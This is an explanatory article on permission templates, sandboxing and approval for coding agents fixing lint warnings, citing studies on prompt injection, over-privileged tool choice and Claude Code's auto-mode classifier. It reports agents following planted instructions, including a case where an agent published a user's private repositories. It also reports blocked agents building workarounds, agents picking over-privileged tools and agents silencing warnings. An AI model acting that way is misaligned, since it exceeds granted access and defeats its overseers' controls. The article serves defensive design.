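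The risk depends on who starts the second task and what it reads. If the lint agent can start a dependency run and write its description, someone who plants an instruction in a source file can get a package installed in two steps. The same could happen if a model chooses the template based on the text of the agent's issue. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a new session alone doesn't solve this kind of problem, and call for a trusted step that cleans the input first.

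For `semver`, that step could be a short program that accepts only a package name and the location of the import, confirms that the linter reported that package there, and takes the version from the lockfile. No text written by the agent would reach the second run. If the package weren't already in the lockfile, a maintainer would have to choose it.

### Merging two templates in one run

It may seem simpler to add the dependency template's permissions to the lint run as soon as it needs a package. The run would then hold the union of the two sets, with the same weaknesses as the combined maintenance template:

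T(merged) = T(lint) ∪ T(dependency)

Prohibitions also cause problems when templates are merged. In Claude Code, the lint template's deny rule for `package.json` would override the dependency template's permission to edit it, so the merged run still couldn't declare the package. Someone would have to delete the deny rule for the whole run.

Bouras and colleagues measured the effect of sharing permissions in a repair workflow with four agents. One coordinated the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. Each project contained a planted instruction to do something the repair didn't need.

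| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action happened | Completed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| One general denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

The shared policy had to allow everything any of the four agents needed. An agent meant only to run tests could therefore also edit source code, and an instruction hidden in the test output could make it do so. With separate permissions, the agent might still attempt the edit, but the harness would block it.

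Separate permissions didn't reduce the number of completed repairs compared with the shared policy, but the average run took 316 seconds instead of 194, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions. The study used five small Python projects and one model, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, the difference between 33 and 3 is large enough that merging templates looks like a bad idea when the agent reads untrusted files.

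A team could instead keep one template and let a run edit source code or install packages, but not both. Noyan tried such rules on the departments' fixed permissions, removing one permission from each forbidden pair before the task began. The rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would never have used both permissions. Noyan suggests waiting until a run has used one permission and then refusing the other, but hasn't tested this.

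Such a rule has to stay in force after the permission that triggered it expires, because the text of a file remains in the agent's context once the agent has read it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep these restrictions in place until the system discards that context.

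## Narrow against broad permissions: the costs on each side

When the lint template stops an agent from declaring `semver` as a dependency, a maintainer has to finish the job. A team could avoid this by letting agents edit any file and install any package. It would then rely on an isolated machine and a careful reviewer to limit the harm, and would have to accept any harm that gets past both.

### The case for narrow permissions

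A broad permission remains available during tasks that don't need it, and an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated can use all of it. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a classic access token, which covers every repository its owner can reach. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two, both read-only. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, even if the agent had tried to follow the instruction.

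Narrow permissions also help when nobody is attacking. The harness blocks `npm install semver` on every run, even after the team switches to another model.

Narrow permissions also make review easier. If a patch can only modify existing files in `src`, the reviewer doesn't have to look for a changed lockfile, a disabled lint rule or an edited test, and can concentrate on the eight fixes that needed judgement. No one seems to have measured how much time this saves.

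### The case for broad permissions on an isolated machine

Whoever writes a template has to predict what the job will need, but some of the best fixes, such as installing missing type definitions, are hard to predict. With broad permissions, nobody has to update a list of folders when the project moves its source code, or work out why a test tool stopped running. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Stripe, whose agents have full permissions on isolated machines, avoids much of this work.

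*Permission Denied* has the most direct measurements of the drawbacks of restrictions. It tested twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed connections to 205 listed domains, made system folders read-only and took away administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell under the policy, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Grok 4.5's cost per task also rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

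Blocked agents seldom gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the restrictions, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. In a sample of 200 restricted runs by one agent, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code.

These results are weaker evidence against task templates than they first appear. On the tasks that were still possible, average success fell by 7.4 points, but removing administrator rights alone lowered it by 5.6. Those rights are safe to grant on an isolated machine, and lint fixing doesn't need them. Every task also had the same policy, which the agents weren't told about. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it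 fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Permissions that fit the job therefore seem to reduce success only slightly.

Isolation has some of the same drawbacks as narrow permissions. Refused network connections were the most common kind of block in *Permission Denied*, and an isolated machine usually restricts the network too.

### The harms that isolation contains

If an agent deletes the wrong folder on a disposable machine, the team loses one run. But the agent's patch is meant to leave the machine, and isolating the agent doesn't change the patch's contents.

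| Harm | Isolated machine | Lint template |
|---|---|---|
| The agent damages files on the machine | Contained | Partly prevented |
| A new package's install script steals credentials | Contained if the machine holds none | Prevented |
| The patch brings a bad dependency into the product | Not contained | Prevented |
| The patch turns off a lint rule | Not contained | Prevented |
| A mistaken edit to a source file breaks the product | Not contained | Not prevented |

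A bad dependency can do most of its damage after the merge, when colleagues' computers and customers' servers install it, as could have happened with the compromised `eslint-config-prettier`.

A template and an isolated machine prevent different harms, so a team can use both. A team that already isolates its agents has to decide whether a template would prevent enough additional harm to justify blocking some tasks.

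### When a ban pays

For a single operation, such as adding a package, a ban pays when

n × e < u × d

where n is the share of tasks that need the operation, e is the cost of one escalation, u is the share of tasks in which the agent would use the operation needlessly, and d is the average loss each time it does.

In an invented example, agents run 1,000 lint-fixing tasks under a ban on adding packages. If 20 of the tasks need a package and each escalation takes a maintainer 15 minutes, the ban uses 300 minutes of maintainer time. If agents would otherwise add a needless package in 10 other tasks, the ban saves time overall when each of those additions would have taken more than 30 minutes to deal with. If they would do so in only one task, that addition would have to take more than 300 minutes.

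A reviewer may spot and remove an unneeded package in 10 minutes, so for the ban to be worthwhile, much of the loss has to come from rare disasters. Suppose one unneeded package in 1,000 turns out to be malicious and takes 500 hours to clean up. This raises the average loss by 30 minutes, to 40, and the ban is worthwhile. If the rate is one in 2,000, the average loss is 25 minutes and the ban isn't worthwhile. A team will rarely know this rate to within a factor of two.

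The rule also leaves out upkeep. If maintaining the ban takes another five hours over the same 1,000 tasks, the ban takes up twice as much time and the threshold rises from 30 minutes to 60. And the rule assumes that a blocked agent reports the problem. If the agent silences the warning instead, the loss may be greater, and nobody may notice it.

Few of these quantities have published measurements:

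- **Tasks that need the operation (n).** There is no published figure for lint fixing. Twist and Zhang found that 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency, but they covered all kinds of work and didn't separate needed additions from needless ones.
- **Cost of an escalation (e).** *Permission Denied* measured the agent's share of this cost. Successful runs under the strict policy took 13% more time and 26% more tokens than comparable runs without it. The maintainer's 15 minutes is a guess.
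- **Needless use (u).** In Dhuri's experiment, agents with an unrelated rules file and nothing to block them crossed a limit in 4 of 60 runs. One of the four was an unwanted package. The files in those projects encouraged the agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.
- **Loss from a needless use (d).** This is the hardest to measure, because it depends on rare attacks and on what the product does.

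A team can use its own records to count the lint warnings that agents reported as blocked by the ban on new packages, and to measure how long maintainers took to resolve them. To estimate how often agents would add packages needlessly, it can rerun old lint tasks without the ban on a disposable machine and count the packages that nobody needed. The harm from an unneeded package will remain a matter of judgement.

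### Approval by people

A team can require a person to approve each use of an operation instead of banning it. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that people review such requests carefully. They cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's account of auto mode, where the figure appears, doesn't give a sample size or time period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%.

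Most permission requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. For better evidence, Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor, giving 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many.

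The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative to manual approval when it published the result. But the gap between 13.6% and adequate protection is too large for these weaknesses to explain. Users also widen permissions to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost any command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

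A narrow template could make approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. A maintainer is more likely to read the only request from a lint-fixing run, such as permission to declare `semver` as a dependency, than the sixtieth request of the day. Nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues also cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which found that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The paper introduced ToolPrivBench, the benchmark that Tu and Tu also used. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools that can do the job, three of which have more power than the job needs. The less powerful tools can fail with a temporary error, and the benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all three less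 powerful ones.

The errors account for much of the result. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after a single failure in 13 scenarios and after two failures in 35. In the coding scenarios, rates ranged from 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B, with four of the eleven models above 30%. The overall count of six is not very stable either, since two of those models fell below 30% when another group repeated the test on four of them.

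Elastic least privilege is Parkinson and colleagues' attempt to combine small permissions with fewer interruptions. An agent begins each task with a small baseline and can borrow more from a wider set that its owner approved in advance. It pays for each borrowed permission from a budget that refills over time, and it can see the price before it chooses. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden at any price. The price per minute is

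price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the same weight that limits how long an agent may hold a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and, for administration, 9. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. In the paper's example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send or change things outside. With one of these present, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third.

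Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build after reading public issues, which are untrusted input. Borrowing read access to the public code uses 1.5 points a minute. Adding write access lets the agent change things outside, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute, or 14 with the 2 points added for a second request. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 points. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

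In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent borrow read access to one private repository after another. The rising price stops it after eight repositories, but by then it has seen private code, and only the fixed ban on the forbidden combination prevents it from publishing any. Both examples come from a small simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and Parkinson and colleagues don't present them as empirical results. They also acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a leak can happen in seconds.

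For lint fixing, a budget would probably let one needless package through, because a single request uses little of the budget. A team that wants no dependency changes would have to exclude them from the set the agent may borrow from, which is an ordinary ban.

The proposal also assumes that agents respond to prices. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with the ToolPrivBench scenarios, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, with its rate of over-privileged tool selection falling from 38.4% to 19.1%. Notes about response times produced no such drop on any model, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

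Most of the improvement came from Qwen3.5-397B using powerful tools later. The share of scenarios in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In one scenario, about publishing an article, the model without the notes switched to a powerful tool after one error. With the notes, it tried each ordinary tool once before switching. When also instructed to prefer the least privilege, it retried the first tool, which worked. With both the notes and the instruction, it completed 51.1% of all scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

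This experiment didn't enforce a limit or charge a budget, so that part of the proposal is still untested. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible costs are easy to add alongside enforcement but can't replace it.

### Approval by a model

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, to approve actions. The classifier reviews commands and other potentially damaging actions before they run, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, while runs started with `claude -p`, the usual command for unattended work, start in manual mode.

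Anthropic and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, have published very different error rates.

| Test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
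| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that were deliberately hard to judge, such as cancelling a stale job when similar jobs belonged to other people. They stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which come mostly from ordinary work. On their requests, auto mode slightly raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% to 32.8%. Anthropic's figure of 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

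The stress test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of a set of synthetic attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, attempted 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had little to prevent in that test. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation and says an attack might come through a malicious third-party package.

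Auto mode can't replace a dependency ban, because it looks for dangerous actions and most needless packages aren't dangerous. It also doesn't review edits to files inside the project, including `package.json`, on the reasoning that people can check them through version control. A team can still enforce the ban with deny rules, which apply before the classifier checks an action. Claude Code also ends an unattended run after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, so a lint run could stop with warnings still unfixed.

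A template and a classifier can work together. The template would block operations that a lint fixer never needs, and the classifier would check commands whose effects can't be determined by a text rule. The combination would be more useful for open-ended jobs than for lint fixing, where the list of allowed commands is short enough to write out.

### How many templates to have

With more templates, each can fit its tasks more closely, but someone has to maintain them all, and the person or program that assigns tasks has more ways to choose wrongly. Noyan's models often withheld permissions that tasks needed, and similar templates would probably be easy to confuse. With fewer templates, each has to cover more kinds of work, so more permissions go unused.

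Company reports don't settle how broad an agent's permissions should be. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says its development process no longer depends on hand-curated lists of allowed commands. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. These customer stories, published by the vendor, don't compare unwanted changes before and after the switch. Spotify has described a much narrower agent and Stripe a much broader one, but neither has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same work.

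The break-even rule can help a team decide whether to add a template. Suppose the 20 lint tasks that need a package all need type definitions. The team could write a second lint template that allows packages from an approved list of type definitions. If it sends 15 of the 20 tasks to that template, it avoids 15 escalations and saves 225 minutes. If the template takes 240 minutes a year to maintain, it takes more time than it saves at 1,000 tasks a year, but at 2,000 it saves 450 minutes and is worth adding. A fuller calculation would subtract the time lost on tasks that the team sends to the wrong template.

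Splitting a template makes sense when two kinds of work need different permissions and the difference matters, as with editing source code and changing dependencies. Separate templates for removing unused imports and changing quotation marks would add upkeep and chances for error without removing any permissions, because both jobs edit the same files with the same commands. Each task's list of findings can limit a run to particular files without another template.
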